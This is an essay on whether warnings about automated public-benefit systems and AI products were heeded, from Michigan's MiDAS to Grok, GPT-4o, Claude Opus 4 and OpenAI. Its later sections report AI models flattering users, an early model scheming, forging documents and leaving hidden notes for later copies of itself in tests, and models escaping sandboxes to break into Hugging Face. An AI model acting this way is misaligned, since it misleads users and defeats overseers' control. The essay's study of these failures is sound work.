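Michigan's unemployment agency began using a fraud-detection system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' reports with their employers' and sent claimants a questionnaire when the two differed. Many people never saw the questionnaire because it went to an online account they had stopped using. If they didn't answer in time, the software could issue a fraud finding with no human involved, and the penalty was four times the supposed overpayment. MiDAS also averaged people's wages, as Robodebt did. The state stopped making fully automated findings in 2015, and later reviewed 22,427 of them and reversed 93%.

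There seems to be no outside warning on record from before the launch. Claimants and their lawyers described the faults after the fraud accusations arrived. A lawyer who knew in advance that failing to respond would count as fraud could have objected immediately, but that rule was inside a system the public had no reason to examine.

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas used their own judgement to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. That year the state gave the decision to an algorithm. A nurse entered answers to a long questionnaire, the software sorted the person into one of a fixed number of groups, and the group determined the hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A lawsuit by Legal Aid of Arkansas revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy wrongly and left out diabetes.

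Again, no specific outside warning from before the change has come to light, probably because the public notice didn't tell people about the algorithm, so they could hardly comment on it. A state judge struck down the rule in 2018 because Arkansas had not given proper notice of the new method. In both cases, critics appeared only after the harm had begun, so it can't be blamed on officials ignoring them. But neither case shows that the harm was unforeseeable.

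### An open forecast: Medicaid in January 2027

In July 2025 Congress passed a requirement that most states check, from 1 January 2027, that many adults on Medicaid work, study or volunteer for at least 80 hours a month. It covers adults aged 19 to 64 who qualify through the Affordable Care Act's expansion of Medicaid, but exempts groups such as parents of young children and people who are medically frail. The federal government can give a state until the end of 2028 to comply if the state is making a good-faith effort.

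The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, estimated that this would increase the number of uninsured people by 5.3 million by 2034. That figure includes people who don't meet the requirement as well as those wrongly removed, though critics often quote it as a forecast of wrongful removals. The narrower claim that automated checks will remove *eligible* people rests mostly on what happened in Arkansas, this time in its Medicaid programme.

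Arkansas introduced a similar 80-hour rule in June 2018. At first people could report their hours only online. About 18,000 people, roughly a quarter of those subject to the rule, lost coverage before a federal judge stopped it in March 2019. Benjamin Sommers and colleagues surveyed low-income adults there and reported in the New England Journal of Medicine that more than 95% of the people the policy targeted seemed to meet the requirement or to deserve an exemption. Employment did not rise. If a quarter lost coverage and at most 5% neither met the requirement nor deserved an exemption, at least 80% of the removals were mistakes. This estimate is rough because the survey relied on self-reports and its sample didn't exactly match the group subject to the rule.

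Supporters of the federal law reply that people can easily keep their coverage. Mike Johnson, the speaker of the House of Representatives, argued in June 2025 that nobody would lose Medicaid unless they chose to. The law also requires states to check the records they already hold, where possible, before asking anyone for proof. This is a serious answer to the worst feature of the Arkansas scheme, but Arkansas also used existing records to excuse most people, and those who lost coverage were among the rest. Payroll records typically show a quarter's earnings but not hours, and they leave out the self-employed. Automatic checks will therefore tend to miss people with irregular work, who also have the most paperwork to send in.

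A state could test the critics' warning by taking a random sample of the people it removed and looking up their wages, studies and medical conditions for the months in question. If most had met the requirement or qualified for an exemption, the critics were right, but if few had, and the state had checked nearly everyone automatically, the warning was a false alarm. A fall in enrolment wouldn't settle the matter, because the law is meant to remove people who don't meet the requirement. States should also publish how many people they removed for missing paperwork and how many got their coverage back within a few months, although the second figure will miss anyone who gave up. Nebraska is the first place to look, because its governor announced a start date of 1 May 2026, eight months before the deadline.

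## Which outside warnings stopped a system before it was used?

The American states mostly launched their benefits systems despite the warnings. The US immigration agency, Apple, the Australian government and the Danish municipality of Gladsaxe each dropped a plan after outsiders objected, before it affected anyone outside a test. Amsterdam's Smart Check had already scored real applicants when the city ended it, so it isn't one of these cases. Stopping this early seems to be unusual. *The Fall of an Algorithm* examined 40 contested systems and found that their owners had abandoned 24, mostly after launch.

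### The US plan to predict who would contribute to society

In June 2017 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) published plans for software that would search social media and other sources for information about visa applicants and visitors. ICE wanted to calculate each applicant's "probability of becoming a positively contributing member of society" and to assess whether they intended to commit crimes or terrorist acts after arriving (quoted in Electronic Frontier Foundation, 2017). It expected to flag at least 10,000 people a year for investigation, according to Privacy International's *US Immigration and Customs Enforcement abandons machine learning to identify terrorists*.

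On 16 November 2017, 54 technology experts wrote to the department to oppose the plan. More than 50 civil society groups sent a separate letter the same day, Fortune (2017) reported. The experts argued that no software could reliably measure the traits that ICE wanted to predict.

The software would have needed past cases to learn from, but no record shows which immigrants contributed to society, and nobody had defined what that meant. ICE would have had to use something it could count instead, such as income or arrests. A program that predicted income perfectly would still give a low score to a student or someone caring for a sick parent. The agency would also have struggled to find the software's mistakes, because a person refused a visa never gets the chance to prove the forecast wrong.

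Terrorism is easier to define but extremely rare, so the Dutch Council of State's point about SyRI, that most people who fit a risk profile are innocent, applies even more strongly. If 100 visitors a year were planning an attack and all of them were among the 10,000 people flagged, 99% of those flagged would still be innocent. Real software would probably do far worse, because it would have so few past attackers to learn from.

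ICE had already defended the idea to possible suppliers in July, saying that private companies used this type of analysis to look for outliers and causes of risk and that it wanted to do the same for national security. The civil society letter, published by the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, quotes this answer in a footnote. The comparison is weak because a bank looking for card fraud has many confirmed frauds to learn from, and its customers soon tell it which alarms were false.

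In May 2018 the Washington Post reported that ICE had dropped machine learning from its request and would instead hire a contractor to supply staff. General Dynamics won the $113 million contract that August, according to Sharma (2019) in Lawfare. Dropping machine learning removed the feature that the technology experts had attacked, but it didn't address EFF's broader objection that using people's posts in immigration decisions would discourage them from speaking freely.

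It is unclear how much the letters influenced this decision. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, declared that the department and ICE had "agreed with us" (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats' *Thompson Statement on ICE Abandoning its Extreme Vetting Program*, 2018), but he was an opponent of the program claiming a victory. The privacy association IAPP reported that, according to an ICE spokeswoman, the agency had collected information from industry professionals and others.

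That answer suggests that ICE couldn't find a supplier, and the headline of Techdirt's *ICE Drops Extreme Vetting Software Plan* (2018) gives the same explanation. According to Inkstick, many companies had shown interest at an event ICE held for them in the summer of 2017, but that doesn't prove any of them could build the software. Campaigners may also have helped to scare suppliers away, since they started a petition aimed at IBM on the day of the letters. And if companies told ICE that the job was impossible, they were agreeing with the experts. The retreat fits the warning well, but the evidence linking the two is too weak to count the warning as heeded.

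Privacy International noted continuing concern that ICE would take up the software again. The 2018 decision did not rule that out, because ICE had changed what it was buying without conceding that the prediction was impossible.

### Apple's plan to scan photos on phones

In August 2021 Apple announced that its devices would check people's photos for known images of child sexual abuse before uploading them to iCloud, its online storage service. In the company's description, reproduced in Snopes' *Did Apple Say It Would Scan iPhones for Child Sexual Abuse Imagery?*, the phone would turn each photo into a code, called a hash, and compare it with the hashes of images already known to child protection organisations. An ordinary hash changes completely if somebody alters the picture even slightly. Apple's version, NeuralHash, was designed to recognise edited copies too, according to DW's *US: Apple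 delays rollout of iPhone child abuse scanning tool* (2021).

The critics argued that this would, in EFF's words, open a backdoor to surveillance and censorship around the world. The software looks for any picture whose code is on the list, whether or not it shows child abuse. If a government got codes for photos of a banned protest onto the list, the same software could find the people who kept those photos. Users couldn't check for this, because they can't tell from a code what the picture is.

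Apple at first defended the plan and pledged not to let repressive governments misuse it, according to Silicon UK's *Apple Abandons Plan To Check iOS Devices For Child Abuse Images*. Apple was describing its own intentions, but critics worried about what governments could force it to do. On 3 September 2021, about a month after the announcement, Apple postponed the tool indefinitely. It dropped the plan in December 2022.

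Apple's stated reasons match the warning, which makes this the best-documented link of the four. In a statement quoted in *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning*, Apple said that it made the decision after "extensive consultation with experts" and that companies can protect children without "combing through personal data". When a child safety group challenged the decision in 2023, Apple explained itself in more detail (TidBITS's *Apple Explains Pullback from CSAM Photo-Scanning*, 2023). Erik Neuenschwander, its director of user privacy, wrote that scanning could give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit, lead to "bulk surveillance" and create a desire to search other encrypted messages (IAPP's *Apple details CSAM scanning halt*, 2023). Apple had gone ahead despite much the same arguments in August 2021, and it heeded the warning only after a very public row.

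Apple also had business reasons to drop the plan. It sells its phones partly on privacy, and the plan was damaging that reputation. By 2023 it was answering people who accused it of failing abused children, so it needed to give a principled reason, whether or not that was its actual motive. *The Fall of an Algorithm* cautions that public records can miss motives such as pressure from shareholders.

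Encryption is a less convincing explanation for why Apple dropped the scanning tool. The tool would have checked photos on the phone before they were uploaded, so it could have worked even with the fully encrypted iCloud backups that Apple announced the same month, which Apple can't read. *Apple Abandons CSAM Scanning* describes the decision as surprising for this reason.

### Australia's independent assessments

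Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for about 450,000 disabled people. In August 2020 the government announced that everyone in the scheme, and everyone applying to join, would need an independent assessment of how well they function. This was the least automated of the four plans, because contractors would carry out the assessments, but it is useful mainly because the record shows who was able to stop it.

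Disability groups campaigned against the plan for months. SACOSS, a South Australian welfare body, reported that a parliamentary committee had received 320 submissions, and objected that the government was changing the scheme without properly consulting disabled people. Others feared that people would lose choice and control over their support. These objections were more about fairness and rights than technical flaws. The scheme's Independent Advisory Council, an outside body invited to give advice, also recommended against going ahead with the assessments.

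The government had already trialled the assessments and awarded contracts for them. On 9 July 2021 Linda Reynolds, the minister responsible, asked the state and territory ministers to endorse the plan, and they refused, the Canberra Times reported. According to the meeting's official record (Department of Social Services, 2021), ministers agreed the assessments "would not proceed".

Two documents link the decision to scrap independent assessments to the warnings. In *Disability reform Ministers' meeting on 9 July*, the NDIA, which runs the scheme, describes the decision as agreement with the advisory council's first recommendation. In *Reynolds scraps independent assessments in NDIS after state revolt*, Hastie (2021) reports that Victoria's minister thanked the disabled people who had been "advocating for months".

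A lack of votes explains the timing better than a change of mind by Reynolds. Canberra Daily's *Independent assessments will not go ahead but concerns remain* points out that the changes needed the support of every state, so any state minister could veto them. The ministers' motives may have been partly political, with a federal election due within a year. But party loyalty can't explain all of it, because the New South Wales minister, Alister Henskens, belonged to Reynolds's own party and also welcomed the decision. Cost was a reason to go ahead with the changes. Ministers were still worried about the cost of the scheme, and at the same meeting they commissioned more work on what was driving it.

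The campaigners could have stopped the assessments without persuading Reynolds, by convincing one government with a veto. They won less than the headlines suggested, because the ministers kept the aim of making decisions about access and support more consistent. Reynolds told the ABC that the assessments would not proceed "in their current form", and the ministers promised to design another model with disabled people to meet the same aim.

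### Denmark's model for finding vulnerable children

Gladsaxe, a municipality of about 70,000 people near Copenhagen, noticed in 2016 that it often identified children in difficulty only when they were between 8 and 12. Different departments had seen signs earlier, but nobody had put them together. In *Hvorfor Gladsaxemodellen fejlede*, Kristensen (2022) uses municipal documents and 13 interviews with insiders to reconstruct what happened next.

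Officials chose 44 possible warning signs in the lives of children up to age six. They planned to train a model on the records of every child of that age in the municipality, comparing those known to be vulnerable with the rest. A caseworker would review each family the model flagged and either delete the case or offer help, which the parents could refuse.

The municipality needed permission to combine the records without parents' consent. The council voted 24 to 1 to apply in September 2017, but the interior ministry refused the application that December. Ratner and Schrøder write in *Ethical Plateaus in Danish Child Protection Services* that the ministry liked the idea so much that it wanted to change the law for every municipality.

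The public heard about the model around the start of March 2018, when the government cited it in a plan to combat what it called ghettos. Critics in the national press warned of surveillance, secrecy, biased decisions and misuse of data. Many people also heard that families would collect points, such as 3,000 for a parent's mental illness and 300 for a missed dentist's appointment. *Automating Society 2019* (Alfter, 2019) repeats these figures, but Kristensen says the model was never a points system. Critics who attacked the points may therefore have been wrong about how the model worked, although their objection to combining the records didn't depend on the points.

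Gladsaxe continued the project, and nobody on the council asked it to stop. A new data protection law in May 2018 did not give it the permission it needed, but the children's minister still supported the project in June. On 3 December, thieves took four computers from the town hall, one of which held a spreadsheet with about 20,000 people's identity numbers. The theft had no direct connection with the model, but newspapers quickly linked the two. Eleven days later Liberal Alliance, one of the governing parties, withdrew its support, and in January 2019 officials suspended the project.

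Kristensen concludes that Gladsaxe stopped to keep its residents' trust, which supports the view that the critics mattered. The critics had made the idea so controversial that a burglary was enough to end it. But they had failed to stop it in the spring, and there are other explanations. Officials had given the project lower priority since the autumn, a general election was due by June 2019, and the project had never received legal permission.

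The missing permission alone might have been enough to stop Gladsaxe's system. In *AI i den offentlige sektor*, the legal scholars Küçüksu and Olsen report on a later set of government-backed AI trials in Denmark. Only six of the 22 completed projects went into regular use, though most had no scandal like Gladsaxe's. Legal uncertainty was the second most common obstacle, after problems with data.

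The warning had a clearer effect on later projects. Ratner and Schrøder found that two other municipalities deliberately designed much more limited tools for handling reports about children. One tool sorted emails, and its manager wanted to "avoid the mistakes that others have made". The other showed caseworkers its ratings only after they had decided which reports were urgent. The email tool had no visible effect on practice, so avoiding a scandal also meant giving up most of the hoped-for benefit.

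Denmark may soon remove the legal obstacle. In February 2026 the government published a draft law to let public bodies use AI on personal data, then dropped it when an election was called. A new version is on its way and could speed up the use of AI in municipal casework, including to recommend next steps, according to Computerworld's *AI buldrer ind i den kommunale sagsbehandling* (2026). The deputy head of the social workers' union sees opportunities in this but also warns about it. The law might make a model similar to Gladsaxe's easier to approve, though it wouldn't revive the Gladsaxe model.

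### Judging a warning that prevented its own test

None of these systems ran, so evidence that the warnings were right has to come from something other than the systems' results. The decisions to drop the systems are poor evidence, because Apple would have faced the same bad publicity if its critics had been mistaken, and the Australian states could have blocked a good assessment.

Part of a warning can sometimes be checked even if the system never launches. The experts' case against ICE rests on the lack of a definition and the rarity of terrorism, both of which were already plain in 2017. Their warning is the best supported of the four. Apple's published design shows that the software could search for other images if somebody changed the list, but not whether governments would have demanded this or whether Apple would have given in.

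The theft confirmed that Gladsaxe could lose sensitive data, but it isn't evidence of whether the model would have picked out the right families. Officials could have tested that on old records by checking whether the children it flagged later needed help. However, they would have needed much the same permission to combine the records, so the law that protected families also impeded the test.

The next best evidence comes from a similar model, which Danish researchers built to score reports of possible child abuse and neglect. Two municipalities tried it on 208 cases in 2018 and 2019. Hansen, Sinatra and Sekara (2024) obtained its formula through a freedom of information request and found, in *Failing Our Youngest*, that it treated children differently by age. Under the formula, when a report alleges physical or sexual abuse of a child with no earlier history, a one-year-old scores 6 out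 of 10 and a 16-year-old scores 10.

The model predicted what the authorities would record or do within six months, such as receiving a serious report or placing the child in care, rather than abuse itself. Serious reports included those about crimes the child had committed, which may be one reason teenagers scored higher.

Gladsaxe's model would also have learned from children whom the authorities already considered vulnerable, so it could have overlooked the same kinds of cases they did. The age problem is less likely to apply, because Gladsaxe was looking only at children up to six. Hansen and colleagues had no access to the training data or to any measure of the Gladsaxe model's accuracy, so their audit makes the critics' general worry more credible but doesn't prove that the model would have failed.

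Gladsaxe's former chief executive spoke of a "double ethics", meaning that leaving data unused can also be wrong if a child goes without help as a result. The municipality had another way to reach families, however. Its director for children told Kristensen that a team of four had already offered short-term support to several hundred families in the same situation as those the model was meant to find, and that nobody had refused. If that is right, fewer children may have missed out on help because the model was stopped than its supporters feared, but the team could only approach families whom somebody had already noticed.

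## How have AI companies handled outside warnings?

Apple's critics could object to the photo-scanning plan before the feature reached anyone's phone. People who warn about AI chatbots often can't do this, because the companies keep changing their products after launch. An outsider may have to warn about a system that millions of people already use, and guess how the company will change it next.

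In four cases from 2025 and 2026, people warned about AI companies' products or testing. Not all of them were outsiders, and the fourth case involves both employees and outside researchers.

| Warning | Who gave it | When | What the company did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok, August 2025 | Fifteen uninvited groups, writing to regulators | After the product's launch, before the change they forecast | Made the change |
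| GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI's own testers | Before the launch of an update | Launched the update, then withdrew it |
| Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Apollo Research, an invited outsider | Before launch | Changed the model, then launched it |
| OpenAI's model testing, 2026 | Two OpenAI employees | Months before the failure | Kept to its schedule |
| OpenAI's security, 2026 | Outside security researchers | After launch, before any reported misuse | Fixed the flaws, in one case after a delay |

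### Grok and the limit on real photos

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and also answers users on his social network, X. On 4 August 2025 xAI released Grok Imagine, which makes images and turns them into videos. One of its four video options, "Spicy", allowed nudity. A journalist at The Verge tried it the next day and got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. By 7 August the tool was free to everyone.

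A week later, fifteen consumer, privacy and child-protection groups wrote to America's attorneys general, federal prosecutors and the Federal Trade Commission. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), reports a test from 11 August. At that point xAI offered "Spicy" for images the tool had generated, which could closely resemble real people, but not for real photos that users uploaded.

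The groups doubted that the limit on real photos would last. They pointed out that xAI could remove it at any moment, which "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes", and that the company and Musk had a habit of dropping safeguards in the name of free speech.

The groups' warning was specific, since they named both the mechanism and the victims. It was also conditional, so nobody could have checked the forecast if xAI had kept the limit. Apple's critics had made the same kind of argument about photo scanning, but Apple dropped its tool, whereas xAI later removed its limit.

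Around the new year, users found that they could ask Grok's account on X to undress people in photos posted there. Winters (2026), writing for the Consumer Federation of America in *Renewed and Updated Request for Investigation and Enforcement into Grok*, reports that in August the feature had been in a separate app that made it harder to use real photos. Now Grok did it in a public feed, whatever the age of the person in the picture. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites a figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse that users made with Grok and spread on X.

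The groups correctly predicted that a flood of fakes would follow as soon as xAI allowed real photos. They were slightly wrong about how xAI would allow them, because they expected it to lift the limit inside the video tool. The way it actually happened was worse, because the photos and the audience were already on X.

### Why nobody acted on the August letter

The groups wrote to regulators, who could investigate or sue, and not to xAI. It isn't clear whether anyone at the company who could have kept the limit read the letter. In January Winters asked the same offices to "immediately and publicly open investigations", which suggests that none had publicly done so in the five months since the letter. On that evidence, the American authorities ignored the warning, though prosecutors sometimes investigate without announcing it.

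The regulators had a partial excuse, because prosecutors normally act on breaches of the law and the worst harm described in the letter had not happened yet. But the groups also alleged breaches that had already occurred. By their count, 38 states had laws against AI-generated intimate images of people who hadn't consented, and the tool was already producing nude videos that looked like real people. The groups also complained about the age check, which on phones asked for a year of birth with 2000 already filled in. A regulator could have opened a case on any of these allegations without believing the forecast.

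European law should have made X consider the danger itself. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok. X treated the protection of minors mostly as a matter of checking ages, and in one report it classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, so X should have assessed it. X could leave Grok out because platforms, in practice, decide what their own reports cover.

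xAI may also have had few people to listen to outside warnings. Vergnolle cites a Washington Post report, based on internal documents, that Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025. One estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year.

### What xAI and the regulators did afterwards

X first responded by blaming users. At the start of January, its safety account posted that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The post didn't address the groups' objection, which was to a decision by the company.

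Later that month xAI announced limits on explicit images of real people. In February Reuters found that Grok was still making them, even when the user mentioned that the person hadn't consented, according to InternetUA's *Британська депутатка позивається до xAI Ілона Маска через дипфейки в Grok* (2026). In June the platform was still hosting sexualised deepfakes of famous women, according to IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). The January limits don't count as heeding the August letter anyway, because they came after the harm was public. England's ministers also dropped the calculated grades only after the harm was public.

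Enforcement has been slow. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January 2026 and can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In October Ofcom began deciding whether X had broken the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). By then X was reviewing reports of suspect posts faster, as it had agreed with Ofcom, and had fixed a fault that let some users see pornography without proving their age. Ofcom has therefore narrowed the rest of the case to illegal content and complaints. The European Commission's own investigation was still open on 3 December.

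Users made explicit fake images of Jess Asato, a British MP, after she publicly criticised Musk and Grok. In July she sued xAI for misusing private information and breaking data protection law, and she wants a court to order permanent technical measures. Her lawyers say they found that Grok's internal instructions forbid helping with crime but set no limits on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. If they are right, this supports Winters' claim that the images resulted from "foreseeable and purposeful choices" and not from a chatbot malfunctioning.

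A European ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the same week that Vergnolle's article appeared. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needs another rule as much as it needs to enforce existing ones. The Grok case supports that view, at least on timing, because the American groups based their August letter entirely on laws that already existed.

### GPT-4o and a warning nobody could measure

OpenAI's testers had an advantage over the fifteen groups because they could use the new version before the public did, but their reports were much vaguer.

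On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered people and reinforced their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In response, the company changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually frank account of the episode.

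In the last stage of training, the model writes answers to sample prompts. Several reward signals score each answer, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Some invented numbers show how that can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.7 and a flattering one 0.5, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8. If user ratings make up 30% of the total score, the honest answer scores higher, 0.64 to 0.59. If they make up half, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.65 to 0.60. Training can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one. Each change in the update had looked like an improvement by itself.

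Before launch, OpenAI ran automated tests and gave the new version to a small number of users, whose reactions it compared with those of other users. Both sets of results looked good. Experienced staff also talked to the model at length, in what the company calls "vibe checks". Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. People at OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, but none of these staff named it, and the launch process had no test for it.

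So OpenAI had to choose between favourable figures and a feeling. It launched, and a week later it called this "the wrong call".

The figures were weaker evidence than they seemed, because OpenAI had trained the model partly on what users liked and then checked whether users liked it. A flattering model should do well on that check, so a good result was little help in judging whether the testers' unease was justified. The automated tests could have provided evidence against the update, but they weren't broad or deep enough to catch this behaviour, so only the testers were likely to notice it.

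Still, it wasn't obvious that OpenAI should have stopped the update. Testers will often dislike a change of tone, and a company that cancelled an update each time would release very few. But "slightly off" was too vague to check. A tester who suspected flattery could have asked the model to judge the same weak business plan many times, presenting it sometimes as the user's own idea and sometimes as a stranger's, and counted how often the model rated it higher when it was the user's. That test would have taken an afternoon and given OpenAI a number to weigh against the case for release.

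Outsiders had no chance to help because OpenAI expected the update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance. The company has since promised to describe even small updates and their known limitations, to test for sycophancy, and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also plans to let some users volunteer to try certain models early.

### Claude Opus 4 and Apollo's advice

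Anthropic invited Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4. Unlike GPT-4o's testers, Apollo advised against releasing the version it tested, even for use inside the company, because it found that the model schemed and deceived too readily. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, its report on safety testing, when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025.

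Apollo tests a model by giving it a goal and putting it in an invented situation where it could pursue that goal by deceiving the people in charge. According to the system card, the early version in some of these tests tried to write self-spreading software, forge legal documents and leave hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

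Anthropic agreed that there was a problem and said it had seen similar behaviour in its own tests. It attributed much of this behaviour to the model's willingness to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. Anthropic had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent this. It corrected the problem in later training and judged that the released version did not raise the same concerns.

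This case comes closest to a heeded outside warning. The warning was specific and came before launch, and Anthropic did not release the version Apollo had objected to. But the advice may not have caused the change, because Anthropic had also found the fault and might have corrected it anyway. Early versions of a model are also meant to be improved, so Anthropic gave up much less by following the advice than it would have by cancelling a finished product.

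Apollo objected to an early version of the model, so its advice does not show whether the released version was safe. Anthropic itself decided that the fault no longer mattered. The most useful evidence for outsiders would come from Apollo running the same tests on the released model.

This case differs from GPT-4o mainly in what the testers could show. Apollo could point to specific things the model had done and how often, so Anthropic could look for a cause and check whether the behaviour had gone. Publishing the advice also helped, because although Apollo had no veto, readers could ask Anthropic how it had responded.

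### OpenAI's employees and the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment for testing, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). The New York Times later found that two employees had written to top executives months earlier because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, either to gauge their capabilities or to keep them secure.

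OpenAI employees warned that the company wasn't doing enough about security, and executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to a newspaper that saw the emails. Its report ran in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The employees say the company added no safeguards. A longer version in Chinese, 凤凰网's *美媒：OpenAI AI失控前已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (2026), adds that other staff raised similar concerns over several months and say OpenAI did nothing or acted too slowly.

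These warnings came from inside, from two employees who knew the tests and could write directly to the people in charge. This didn't help them, just as it hadn't helped Colleen Taylor with Robodebt. The people in charge wanted to protect a release date in this case and a budget saving in Robodebt.

The warning identified a specific weakness, though nobody forecast an attack on Hugging Face in particular. Later evidence supports the warning. In September OpenAI disclosed that its latest model had got past new safeguards and reached the internet. When the company reviewed its records, it found earlier cases of unauthorised access that nobody had noticed at the time, as would be expected if monitoring was poor. It is less clear whether better monitoring would have prevented the July attack, because somebody would also have had to see the alarm and stop the model in time.

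Drew Pusateri, a spokesperson for OpenAI, told the New York Times that the company takes every report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns. Pusateri also accepted that OpenAI needed to improve its safety practices faster, and said that it had slowed some of its AI development. In this reply, Pusateri neither disputed that the emails exist nor explained why the executives put the schedule first.

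Google, Meta and Anthropic have disclosed that some of their models, like OpenAI's, got out of test environments. OpenAI has the most known cases, including about a dozen in which its systems broke into organisations, or tried to, without being told to. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who now runs a research group and has criticised the company before, blames poor security and careless training. He adds that the other companies aren't much better.

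### The pause that followed

After the September disclosure, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models and began a full review. On 28 September it announced it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because researchers had raised safety concerns.

OpenAI gave up this release because of a warning, whereas earlier in the year it had told the two employees it would not slow one down. But by September it had already had to explain the Hugging Face attack in public, and its new safeguards had just failed, so its executives could see the danger for themselves.

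Outside experts mostly welcomed OpenAI's decision to halt the rollout. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies how AI agents behave in groups, finds it odd that anyone debates the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. Baronchelli also notes that OpenAI has not released enough information to show how likely this model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore can't yet tell whether the researchers' concerns were correct. Fazl Barez of Oxford calls the decision "great news" but argues that such choices shouldn't depend on a company's voluntary process.

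Barez's objection is strong. The same executives could have answered the researchers as they had answered the two employees, and the public would probably not have heard about it for months. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield goes further, and thinks slowing down is beside the point and wants governments to set enforceable limits.

### Reports from outside security researchers

The New York Times reported that OpenAI at first disregarded outside researchers who found holes in its security. This ought to be the easiest kind of warning to act on, because the flaws already existed and the company could confirm each one within hours.

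On 25 July 2026, Hacktron, a small security firm, reported that it had been able to get into the accounts of some OpenAI employees. This is the best-documented case, though it doesn't fit the heading very well. According to the firm's own timeline, in rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), *Hacking OpenAI*, OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report and paid the firm $6,500 on 1 September. The three researchers thank OpenAI for its attention to detail and speed.

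The newspaper's account of the same events is less friendly. OpenAI first questioned the researchers' methods, and Dane Stuckey, its head of security, wrote contemptuously in a shared chat channel about the lengths they had gone to. He later apologised. The two accounts are compatible if OpenAI's engineers fixed the flaw while its managers were still angry about how Hacktron had found it. The managers had some reason to be angry, since Hacktron had tested a forum that OpenAI's rules explicitly excluded. OpenAI heeded the warning but was rude to the people who gave it, which matters only if the rudeness deters future researchers.

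In a second, worse case in September, the Objective-See Foundation, a security and privacy non-profit, reported a flaw that could expose a user's private ChatGPT conversations. Patrick Wardle, who works there, told the New York Times that the report stalled in OpenAI's official channel until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who all answered quickly. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid $500, which Wardle thought was low for such a serious flaw.

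Hacktron's researchers had also written to friends at OpenAI on the day of their report. An official channel that works best for people with contacts inside the company is not much use to anyone else. Someone with a correct report and no contacts would probably have waited longer than Wardle did, and no newspaper would have covered the delay.

### Larger rewards for finding flaws

Since April 2023, OpenAI has paid outsiders for reporting security flaws through a bug bounty program. The top reward was $20,000 at first and rose to $100,000 in 2025, according to ITPro's *OpenAI announces five-fold increase in bug bounty reward*.

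In early November 2026, about five weeks after the New York Times report, OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards again (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses. The maximum base reward for the most exceptional finds is still $100,000, but bonuses can raise the total to $172,000. Researchers earn more for a clear report with reliable proof, and more again if they keep submitting reports.

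The timing suggests that OpenAI was responding to the bad publicity, though OpenAI says the change is meant to encourage independent researchers. It also agreed to top up any reward from the previous 30 days that would have been larger under the new rates. Hacktron and Objective-See had both received their money before October, so they narrowly missed the top-up.

OpenAI also began inviting outsiders to test its security. On 2 November it announced a project in which researchers from a firm called Cathedral will join OpenAI staff in attacking the company's defences (OpenAI). Four days later it announced a partnership with Hacktron to test the connections between its systems and other companies' services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026). Hacktron had been an unwelcome outsider about three and a half months earlier. It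 will presumably see more of OpenAI's systems now, but it also has an interest in keeping OpenAI as a customer.

These bounties would not have gone to the people who gave the other warnings, because they reward flaws that a researcher can demonstrate and an engineer can repair. OpenAI gave nearly that reason in 2023 for excluding its models' behaviour from the scheme, saying that such problems "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*. Warnings about sycophancy, or about a company monitoring its tests too loosely, concern problems of this kind.

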